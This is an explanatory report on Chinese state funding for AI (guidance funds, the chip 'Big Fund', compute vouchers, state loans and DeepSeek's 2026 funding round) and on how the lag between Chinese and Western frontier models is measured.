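# Chinese State Investment in AI and the Gap Between Chinese and Western Frontier Models

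## The developers, the public money and what "months behind" means

China's central and local governments put public money into AI companies, chip makers and data centres. They have treated AI as a national priority since 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to develop it. Other governments fund the same things, on a smaller scale or in different ways. Several Chinese companies now build language models that come close to the best American ones but have not so far overtaken them. People disagree about how much public money there is, what it does for the companies that receive it, and how large the gap is between the best Chinese and Western models. In 2026, published estimates of the gap ranged from "around 3 percent" to nine months, partly because people used the same name for different measurements.

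### Models, compute and weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict the next fragment of a text (a token). Training sets those numbers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in the world at a given date, so a model can lose that status within months. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that developers often train such models on the largest datasets and with the most computing power.

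Compute means processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Developers first use it for pre-training, which adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. They then use it for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing software and training strengthens whatever led to success. Running the model, known as inference, uses compute for every answer to a customer and every attempt during reinforcement learning. For its M4 model, the Shanghai company MiniMax used 20% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. It says reinforcement learning and evaluation together account for 30–40% of its research and development compute. A lab short of chips therefore trains smaller models or runs fewer experiments, and it also serves fewer customers. Memory can be a tighter limit than processing power. MiniMax named the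 capacity of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, as a primary constraint on its work.

In Luong's figures for 2025, the largest American training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵, roughly a thirtieth as many.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Fully open-source models also come with their code and training data, but most models that people call "open" are only open-weight, as Luong points out. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's website or programming interface (API). Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but hardware requirements and licence terms can limit who can use them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes when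 heavily compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. No home computer can run a model that large. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that, under the licence, a company that sells the model as a service and takes more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name.

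Chinese labs have also begun to withhold some model weights. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy of judging the risks of downloads separately from those of online access, so it may offer a model on its website without releasing the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that a copy run by someone else may lack the developer's safety filters.

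### The labs

The non-profit 80,000 Hours sorts the Chinese developers into technology giants, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups. DeepSeek, the best known of the start-ups, released its newest model, V4.1-Flash, in September 2026. The model has 552 billion parameters, and the company reported that it beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). DeepSeek has raised about 100 billion yuan ahead of a planned share listing (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic*, 2026).

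Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in early November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, which is a cheaper way to improve a model than pre-training a new one. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University, and in January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Its GLM-5.4 dates from 23 November 2026. The model passes its input through 28 of its layers twice, which adds depth without adding parameters, and Z.ai will release the weights once it finishes its safety work, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026).

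Former engineers from the surveillance firm SenseTime founded MiniMax in 2021, and the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It launched its M4 model on 3 December. According to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), MiniMax places M4 at the front of Chinese and open models but concedes that it lags well behind the best models outside China.

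Among the large technology companies, Alibaba has the widest reach, since its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. But it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without releasing the weights, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It released a smaller Qwen4 model with open weights on 4 December. Tencent has Hunyuan 4. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, leads in video generation but last made a major update to its Seed language model in June, according to UDN's *字節跳動拚AI代理賽道 擬推出類似Meta Muse的AI助手*.

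The leading Western developers are Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5.2; OpenAI, with its GPT-6.2 models; and Google, with Gemini 4. None of these three publishes the weights of its flagship models. Meta and SpaceXAI also have models near the front. The main Western open-weight developers are smaller companies such as France's Mistral, which published the weights of Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released its weights. The commercial gap between Chinese and Western developers is wider than the technical one. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Companies with so little income from customers depend more on investors.

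### From the 2017 plan to the autumn of 2026

The 2017 plan set goals for AI across manufacturing, health care, transport, public administration and the military, and encouraged open-source platforms. In August 2025 the State Council followed it with the "AI+ Initiative", which made wide adoption the main aim.

Meanwhile, from 2019 the US and Dutch governments blocked sales to China of the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

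DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model came close enough to the American leaders, at a low enough price, that the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. A preview of DeepSeek V4 followed on 24 April 2026, then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world shortly after its launch, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. By September it had slipped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Kimi K3 itself had not changed, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, and a model drops one place for each newcomer that scores even slightly higher.

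Western developers kept releasing models through the autumn. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were out by late October, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 followed. In November the US government closed a gap in its chip rules. Chinese labs had been using the gap to rent American chips in data centres abroad. Under the new rule, a supplier needs an export licence if the foreign data centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

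### What counts as state support

Public money reaches companies in several forms, and a yuan in one form can be worth more to a company than a yuan in another. Economists call a transfer a subsidy to the extent that its terms are better than the market would have given the company.

| Form | What the state does | How much of it is subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays money and asks for none back | All of it |
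| Share purchase | Buys part of the company, often through a government guidance fund (an investment fund seeded with public money) | Whatever it paid above the price a private investor would have paid |
| Cheap credit | Lends through a state bank below the market rate | The interest the company saves |
| Subsidised compute | Rents out chips cheaply, or pays part of a data centre's power bill | The discount |
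| Purchases | Buys licences or services from the company | Whatever it paid above the market price |

Reported state support can be much larger than the subsidy it contains. If a state fund pays 100 million yuan for 1% of a company that private investors value at 10 billion yuan, there is no subsidy, because the stake is worth what the fund paid. If the fund pays 100 million yuan for a stake in another company that private investors would have bought for only 80 million, the subsidy is 20 million. A one-year loan of 100 million yuan at 2%, where a commercial bank would have charged 5%, contains a subsidy of 3 million. Together with a grant of 100 million yuan, which is all subsidy, these deals could be reported as 400 million yuan of state support, of which 123 million is subsidy. The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies takes a similar approach to shares, treating a government's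 purchase as a benefit only if it departs from the usual practice of private investors.

State shareholding can still matter. When a start-up could find no private backer at any reasonable price, the benefit of state investment is hard to calculate because there is no market price to compare it with. Having a state fund as a shareholder may also reassure other investors or give officials a say in the company. These effects are worth looking for in the evidence, but they are a poor reason to count the whole stake as a gift.

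Luong reports that the governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, but that data centres there were running at only 20–30% of capacity. The Chinese state also pays part of users' charges for access to models and buys licences outright. Luong links this support to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software. Such purchases can help a lab without appearing in any list of its investors.

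### Score gap and lag

A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date. On 23 October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, and the leader, Opus 5.5, scored 58, as the programmer Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). About a month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the same index and the new leader, Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap grew from 3 points to 18 partly because the new leader was stronger. Kimi's own score fell because Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index in between so that labs could not train on most of it, as PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

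A gap in points can also be expressed as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at "around 3 percent" in early October. The scores above give a gap of about 5% in October and 28% in November. These percentages don't measure how far behind a developer is in time, since a 3% gap might take a week or a year to close.

Lag measures the gap in time, and it has two versions. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Sebastian Raschka, a language-model researcher, calculates it for open-weight models using one fixed early version of an index, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the results. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the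 same comparison gave 93 days, because a backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. The result also depends on the starting point. Counting back from 23 October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro first went online, gives 52 days.

Other backward-looking estimates of the gap are longer. 80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Raschka's series also measures something slightly different, since it follows open-weight models from any country, including Meta's Llama, and leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max.

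The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Let L(t) and F(t) be the levels of the leader and the follower at time t. The backward-looking lag b solves L(t − b) = F(t), and the forward-looking lag f solves F(t + f) = L(t). The two are equal if the follower moves along the leader's path at a constant delay. Suppose instead that the leader is at 100 and gains 10 points a month, while the follower is at 40 and gains 5. The leader was at 40 six months ago, so b is six months. The follower needs twelve months to reach 100, so f is twelve months. The backward-looking lag can be measured now, but the forward-looking lag depends on the follower's future progress and has to be forecast.

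People often treat a measurement of the past gap as a forecast. 80,000 Hours, for example, tells readers to expect whatever worries them about today's strongest American AI to come from China about six months later. That holds if Chinese labs keep their pace, and late in 2026 there were reasons to doubt that they would. KIberblick reports, citing insiders, that the November chip rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and lengthen the interval between Moonshot's top models from six months to twelve or more. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is also a projection. It starts from an estimate of three to six months and adds the effect of tighter chip rules and of American defences against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

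The expected time to parity is a third measure of the gap. ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming told staff that the company, which plans to invest up to $70 billion over three years, would not match the top American labs technically until 2029 or 2030, according to City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*. Parity would mean matching the American labs' level at that time, so a company could reach today's frontier long before then.

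## Official plans, budgets and funds in China

Chinese officials publish a great deal about what they want to fund and how large each fund should become, but much less about how much money has been paid out and which companies received it.

### From plan to fund

A five-year plan names the industries the state wants to grow, and ministries, provinces and cities then write matching plans. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that the Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) call for more venture capital and for ways to raise funding and share risks in "future industries". On 7 January 2026 eight central departments issued opinions on "AI + manufacturing". *“人工智能+制造”政策指挥棒+政府投资基金组合拳* (崔 and 左, 2026), a study for the rating agency Dagong, connects the opinions to the new plan and describes a shift in AI policy since 2021 from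 technical breakthroughs towards use in industry and society.

Official plans steer money even when they don't specify amounts. Officials and investors use stock phrases from them, such as "strategic emerging industries", to filter new investments, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which draws on several weeks of interviews with investors and start-up employees in China.

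The main instrument is the government guidance fund. *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025) defines these as funds that governments at any level set up from their budgets, alone or with "social capital", to support chosen industries, for instance by buying shares. The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that "social capital" covers all money from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned companies and state banks. A fund that officials say has drawn in social capital may therefore have no private investors.

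Local governments had their own reason to use funds. In 2014 the central government restricted the tax breaks, subsidies and cheap land they had used to compete for companies, and many began buying shares instead. Deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, by Wang's account, while state-owned investors supplied 82% of new commitments to funds in 2024. The state's share was 74% in the first half of 2026, according to Yang and Zhang (2026) in *China's private equity and venture capital fundraising jumps 79.8% in H1*. Private equity and venture funds raised 559 billion yuan across all industries in those six months, so about 414 billion came from state-backed investors.

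### One yuan's route to a company

The national venture capital guidance fund, the newest of China's national funds, began work on 26 December 2025. The central government supplies 100 billion yuan to a national fund company, which invests in three regional funds covering Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. State-owned firms manage all three, including CICC Capital in the north and Shenzhen Capital Group in the south, as listed in China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025).

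Other investors then add money to the regional funds. On 28 February 2026 the northern fund raised its registered capital from 29.6 billion to 50 billion yuan, and three insurance companies were among the new investors. According to *创投引导基金增资 3家险资机构“尝鲜”* (刘, 2026), all three insurers and the fund's manager belong to the group of the sovereign wealth fund China Investment Corporation, so the insurers' investment brought in little money from outside the state.

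Each regional fund must put at least 80% of its investment into sub-funds and may invest the rest directly in projects. Private venture capitalists typically run the sub-funds. A regional fund may not be the largest investor in any sub-fund, and the average size of its sub-funds may not exceed 1 billion yuan. Each sub-fund must put at least 70% of its capital into seed-stage and early-stage companies. The sub-fund buys shares for cash, and it and its investors get money back when the company lists on a stock exchange or someone buys the shares.

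Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds. Suppose that the national company passes on its whole 100 billion, that the regional funds hold 50 billion each, and that 600 sub-funds all reach 1 billion. In billions of yuan, the tiers then look like this:

| Tier | Total capital | Received from the tier above | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| National fund company | 100 | – | 100 |
| Three regional funds | 150 | 100 | 50 |
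| 600 sub-funds | 600 | 120 | 480 |
| Sum | 850 | 220 | 630 |

A regional fund puts 0.80 yuan of each yuan of central money into sub-funds, alongside 0.40 yuan from the region's other investors and 4.80 yuan from new investors. The regional fund invests the remaining 0.20 yuan directly in companies it picks.

The table also shows two reasons to be cautious about large totals. The registered capital of every entity adds up to 850 billion yuan, but this counts 220 billion twice, the second time at a lower tier. Officials say the fund will mobilise a trillion yuan, far more than the 630 billion left after removing the double count. Reaching a trillion would require several hundred more sub-funds, or counting money that other investors put into the same companies.

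### Why the money turns impatient

China's national venture capital guidance fund will last twenty years, ten for investing and ten for selling its stakes, and a finance ministry official said the ministry would not judge it by the profit or loss of a single project or year, according to Zhu (2025), in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*.

Each investor further down the chain adds conditions. Local governments often demand reinvestment (*fantou*), which requires companies to bring capital back to the local economy in return for a city's money. For example, if a city puts 100 million yuan into a sub-fund and sets a ratio of 1.5, 150 million yuan has to come back, perhaps as a factory or a second office. According to Wang, local officials are in a hurry because they change posts every three to five years and want visible progress before their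 next review. A company may therefore spend money on an office that it would not otherwise have opened.

In January 2025 the State Council barred governments from setting up funds to lure companies, but only encouraged them to reduce or drop reinvestment ratios. The national venture fund does not require reinvestment, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), but a city that invests in one of its sub-funds could still ask for it.

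Fund managers add the buy-back clause, also called a redemption right. It lets an investor sell its shares back to the company or its founder at an agreed price if certain conditions are not met, most often if the company has not listed by a deadline. For example, a sub-fund might pay 50 million yuan for 10% of a start-up, with a five-year deadline and simple interest of 8% a year. If the start-up misses the deadline, the fund can demand 70 million yuan. The investment then works like a loan at 8%, which the start-up may struggle to repay if it has already spent the money on chips and salaries.

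These terms are close to the market average. *汉坤2025年度VC/PE项目数据分析报告* (2026) covers about 250 venture and private equity deals that the law firm Han Kun closed in 2025, and reports buy-back rights in 79.72% of them. Of those, 83.43% allowed a buy-back after a missed listing. Where the price was the original sum plus simple interest, the average rate was 8.03% a year. Among deals with buy-back rights in companies registered in mainland China, 51.64% made founder and company jointly liable in all circumstances. According to Wang, fund managers have begun to enforce the clauses aggressively and have put founders who cannot pay on a national blacklist of debtors. Managers have another reason to act quickly, because guidance from the Supreme People's Court requires investors to use the right within six months of its trigger.

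In Han Kun's figures, 86.52% of mainland-registered deals had buy-back rights, against 66.20% of deals through offshore companies. State-linked investors took part in more than half of the mainland-registered deals, but the figures do not show that state money causes the difference, because the offshore group includes more American start-ups, whose investors rarely use such rights. The overall share of deals with buy-back rights was also the lowest in nine years, partly because founders have learnt to resist them. The sample covers only the law firm's own clients, across all industries.

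In *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, forbids government funds to pass off debt as equity in ways that add to local governments' hidden debts. The ban doesn't seem to cover a founder's promise to buy back shares, since the founder would owe the money. The government is also trying to make stakes easier to sell, which would reduce the need for buyback clauses. In March 2026 the head of the NDRC announced a national fund for mergers and acquisitions, according to Xinhua's *China to set up national M&A fund to support venture capital investment* (2026).

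### The main funds

| Fund | Start | Size (billion yuan) | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund ("Big Fund"), three phases | 2014, 2019, 2024 | 138.7, 204 and 344 | State investors, chiefly the finance ministry and China Development Bank |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60.06 | The Big Fund's third phase and a state-owned asset manager in Shanghai |
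| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100, meant to grow to 1,000 | Central government; others join lower down |
| Guangzhou AI fund | April 2026 | 20 | City and districts at most 40% |

The Big Fund invests in China's chip industry, which matters to AI because American export rules limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy abroad. Its first phase backed the chip maker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and equipment suppliers such as NAURA. The third phase has 19 investors, all state-owned, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024). The finance ministry holds 17.44% and an arm of China Development Bank holds 10.47%, according to register entries listed by TechNode (2024). China Daily (2024) reported that six state banks planned to put in 114 billion yuan, nearly a third of the total. Banks that invest in such a fund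 use depositors' and shareholders' money for industrial policy without it passing through the state budget.

The authorities approved the National AI Industry Investment Fund on 17 January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The third phase of the Big Fund and a private equity firm under a Shanghai state-owned asset manager control it, according to Qi in *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. Adding its 60 billion yuan to the Big Fund's 344 billion therefore counts some of the same money twice. The fund can invest anywhere in the AI supply chain, from computing power and data to applications. Zhang Jianhua, the industry ministry official who oversees it, singled out robots and other AI with a physical body, according to Cao in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*. The fund has also invested in language-model developers, whose investors are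 covered in the next section.

City funds work the same way, with smaller sums. Guangzhou announced a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026, and the city and its districts will contribute at most 8 billion of it. The first three sub-funds will hold between 0.5 and 3 billion yuan each, according to Song's *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (2026), so together they can hold at most 9 billion, less than half the announced total. The fund must also earn at least 4% a year, which is hard to do with early-stage companies because many of them fail. In January 2026, three of Shanghai's city funds picked 17 sub-funds, including six for AI, from 53 applicants. According to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026), the city funds plan to contribute 4.71 billion yuan out of 22.89 billion, or about a fifth.

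### Target, committed and paid-in capital

A fund's target is the sum it hopes to raise, its committed capital is what investors have promised, and its paid-in capital is what they have handed over. The 344 billion yuan for the Big Fund's third phase is committed capital. In its *Announcement on External Investment* of May 2024, Bank of China said it would invest 21.5 billion yuan for a 6.25% stake in the third phase and pay within ten years. If all 19 investors paid in equal annual installments over ten years, the fund would receive 34.4 billion yuan a year. Newspapers can easily confuse committed and paid-in capital. Four days after the fund was registered, Taipei Times (2024) reported that the finance ministry had "paid-in capital of 60 billion yuan", but 60 billion is the ministry's whole commitment.

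The best-known figure for guidance funds as a whole, 7.7 trillion yuan, is also committed capital. It comes from a count by the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO that runs to the end of 2024 and that Wang explains in a footnote. The count covers 2,178 funds, including 155 public-private partnerships that build infrastructure. Without the partnerships, 2,023 funds remain, with 6.44 trillion yuan. The partnerships account for the other 1.26 trillion, or more than 8 billion yuan each, compared with about 3 billion for an ordinary guidance fund. Investors had committed 62% of the 2,023 funds' combined target of 10.39 trillion. The count does not show how much of the 6.44 trillion they have paid.

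Multiplying the total promised for guidance funds by AI's share would overstate spending on AI. According to Wang, nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, but that share is of money invested. Applying it to the promised total gives 1.6 trillion yuan, an amount that has not been spent.

Data on the money actually raised or spent are fragmentary. Luong, Arnold and Murphy, in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, counted 1,741 funds in early 2020 with a target of 11 trillion yuan and found that they had raised 4.76 trillion, though that figure may include money that was only promised. In Shanghai's Pudong district, registered funds had a total size of more than 2.3 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, but the Shanghai government's *Pudong registered funds exceed 2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports investments of only 34.4 billion over the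 previous three years, about 1.5% of the total. These figures include private as well as state funds, and some funds may have invested earlier or in ways that the district's venture capital report leaves out.

Since January 2026, the NDRC has required each new government fund to enter a national register within 20 working days of receiving its first paid-in capital, so officials will at least know which funds have received money. The State Council also wants fund managers' fees to be generally based on paid-in or invested capital, which would make it less profitable to announce a large fund and leave it unfunded.

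### Grants, computing power and loans

Much state support takes forms other than shares, such as research funding. The 2025 budget set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology research in every field, 95.9 billion more than in 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Some of the money for AI research is awarded through competitive grants. In June 2026 the office for a national programme on "next-generation artificial intelligence" invited applications for its first round of the year, according to NYU Shanghai's notice to its researchers, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026).

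A compute voucher is a local government coupon that covers part of a company's bill for rented computing power. If the voucher covers 30%, a start-up that rents chips for 1 million yuan pays 700,000. Shanghai offers something similar at Mosu Space, its cluster for language-model companies. According to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, Mosu Space has a "compute supermarket" with 16 suppliers and offers start-ups packages of computing power. More than 150 language-model companies have moved in. Vouchers help small companies most, but they do not increase the supply of chips. Where good chips are scarce, data-centre owners can keep part of the benefit by charging more.

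The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which began in 2022, aims to move computing work from the crowded east coast to western provinces with cheaper power. Model training suits these provinces because no customer is waiting for an answer. Some provinces also discount electricity by up to half, as the previous section described, but the saving is small compared with the price of a chip. A chip that draws one kilowatt around the clock uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a half-price tariff saves about 1,750 yuan a year. Over five years that is about 8,800 yuan, less than a tenth of the price of a 100,000-yuan chip. The discount matters more for Chinese chips that need more power for the same calculation.

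State banks lend far more than the funds invest. The central bank lends to banks at a low rate of 1.25%, up to a total of 1.2 trillion yuan, to refinance loans for innovation and for modernising equipment. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* reports that outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, up 19.8% in a year. China Banking News gives a total of 3.27 trillion for the end of 2024, which would make the rise only 11%. Officials probably changed which firms they count. Both totals include other technology firms, such as makers of batteries or medical devices, as well as AI companies, and only the discount on the interest counts as subsidy.

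In October 2025 the NDRC announced that 500 billion yuan of "policy-based financial instruments" had reached more than 2,300 projects, according to Porylo's *China CNY500 Billion Policy Instruments Disbursed*. This is one of the few large official figures for money already disbursed, but it combines AI with the wider digital economy and with consumer and urban infrastructure.

The three big telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are state-owned and build data centres for AI. China Banking News reported that researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the three, together with companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, about 180 billion more than the year before. The estimate does not separate spending by state-owned companies from spending by private ones. The telecoms companies' spending counts as state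 support only if they would not have built the same data centres for profit.

### Overcapacity

Provinces and cities all tend to fund whatever the central government names as a priority, because backing Beijing's choice is safe for officials and investors. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, called the competition among them "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". The industry ministry then published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market.

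Data centres followed the same pattern. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west, where the national programme wanted them. Many finished centres stood idle or, like those in the western provinces, ran far below capacity, and more than 100 projects have since fallen through, by Wang's account. The leading labs can still be short of computing power, as they say they are, because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips linked together in one place, and a few hundred older chips in a remote province cannot replace them.

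The central government has tried to stop funds from crowding into the same fields. The State Council told governments that, in principle, they should not set up two funds in the same field, and told counties and districts to keep new funds to a minimum. The NDRC's rules warn against blind imitation and require each province to list the sectors its funds may favour. Local practice has been slower to change. In May 2026 a state-owned company in Nankai, a district of Tianjin, set up a 1 billion yuan AI fund, according to Taibo's *Tianjin Nankai District Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Innovation Industry Fund established* (2026).

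Wang argues that the waste also serves the government's aims. Too many suppliers drive down prices, which spreads the technology through the economy and pushes companies to look for customers abroad. She cites electric cars, where about 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 of them closed. The survivors had such low costs that BYD passed Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. In AI, the price war among model makers cut API prices by more than 90%. In the first half of 2025, models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as in all of 2024.

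The figures on use are strong evidence that AI spread quickly, but weaker evidence that overcapacity caused this. Developers everywhere have found ways to run models more cheaply, so prices would have fallen even without 130 competitors. The comparison with cars is also limited. When a car maker fails, its rivals can hire its engineers and take over its suppliers, but the chips in a poorly sited data centre may be out of date before anyone finds a use for them, and the computing time spent on a failed model cannot be recovered. Overcapacity may well bring cheap AI to many Chinese firms, but it does much less for a lab that needs a great deal of computing power in one place to catch up with the American leaders.

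### Gaps in the official figures

The funding targets in official announcements overlap. Shenzhen aims for a trillion-yuan cluster of industry funds by the end of 2026, according to the Shenzhen government's *深圳市促进风投创投高质量发展行动方案（2025－2026）* (2025). The national venture fund also has a trillion-yuan goal, and the merger fund is supposed to mobilise a trillion yuan. A Shenzhen sub-fund with money from the national venture fund could count towards the first two goals, and if the merger fund later bought a company from it, that purchase would count towards the third.

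Funds are also announced long before they raise money, and some never raise any. Yicai reported the plan for the national venture fund on 6 March 2025. The fund started in late December, and its northern regional fund reached 50 billion yuan of registered capital almost a year after the announcement. The national totals do not separate funds that are slow to raise the full amount from funds that never will.

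Statistics differ even on sums already raised. Yang and Zhang's figure for the first half of 2026 and their growth rate of 79.8% imply that funds raised about 311 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. China Lianhe Credit Rating's *2025年上半年股权投资行业运行分析* (2025), which uses Zero2IPO's data, gives 728 billion yuan for the same six months. The compilers probably include different kinds of fund, so growth has to be measured within one series.

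The budget has no line for AI. The science total includes AI research grants, while vouchers and electricity discounts come from city and provincial governments. Tax relief for technology companies is even harder to trace because the state never collects the money.

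## Who finances the Chinese labs: company records

Company ownership in China is better documented than public spending. Every Chinese company has to enter its shareholders and registered capital in a public business registry, and data firms such as Qichacha republish the entries. Registered capital is the nominal sum used to set each shareholder's percentage, and it may be a tiny fraction of what investors paid. DeepSeek's is 19.9 million yuan, although investors have reportedly put in more than 150 billion. The registry is good evidence of who owns what share, but not of what they paid. Listed companies that have invested in a lab sometimes disclose the price in stock-exchange filings, and a lab that lists its own shares has to publish accounts. Unlisted labs publish almost nothing, and most of what outsiders know about their funding terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

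### DeepSeek before the state bought in

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and refused outside capital for three years. The company's money came mainly from High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. DeepSeek released V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, and the V4 preview of April 2026 before any state fund held a share. State shareholding therefore can't explain these models, though DeepSeek may have had other public help, such as tax relief, that the company registry doesn't record.

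In April 2026, DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 10 million to 15 million yuan, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. Liang took all of the increase, which raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%. A partnership held the other 66%. Including his stake through the partnership, he had 84.29% of the economic benefit and all the voting rights.

### Two per cent of the first round

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026 without announcing it. Qichacha put the total at about 51 billion yuan, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek完成約510億A輪融資，投資方包括國家AI產業基金和騰訊等* (2026). 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 傳獲超過500億人民幣* relays a breakdown from people who spoke to the news site The Information: Liang supplied 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund 1 billion. Investors had expected a bigger state role,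 and Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, notes earlier speculation that the Big Fund, the state's chip fund, would lead the round.

Public documents allow a check on the national AI fund's contribution. The registry lists the fund with 0.28% of DeepSeek, as reported in 東方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The price comes from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had put 40 million yuan into a fund run by the investment firm Monolith. Korrun told its stock exchange in July that this fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne. The calculation is short:

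- 2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 = 350.9 billion yuan for the whole company
- 0.28% of 350.9 billion = about 980 million yuan

The registry percentage is rounded, so the true sum could be anywhere from about 965 million to 1 billion, which fits the reported 1 billion. Korrun's percentage also agrees with the registry. Monolith owns 9.7% of the partnership that holds the outside investors' shares, and the partnership owns 8.52% of DeepSeek, so Monolith's indirect stake is 0.826%. Other estimates of DeepSeek's value range from 320 billion to 400 billion yuan. At 400 billion, the state fund's stake would be worth 1.12 billion.

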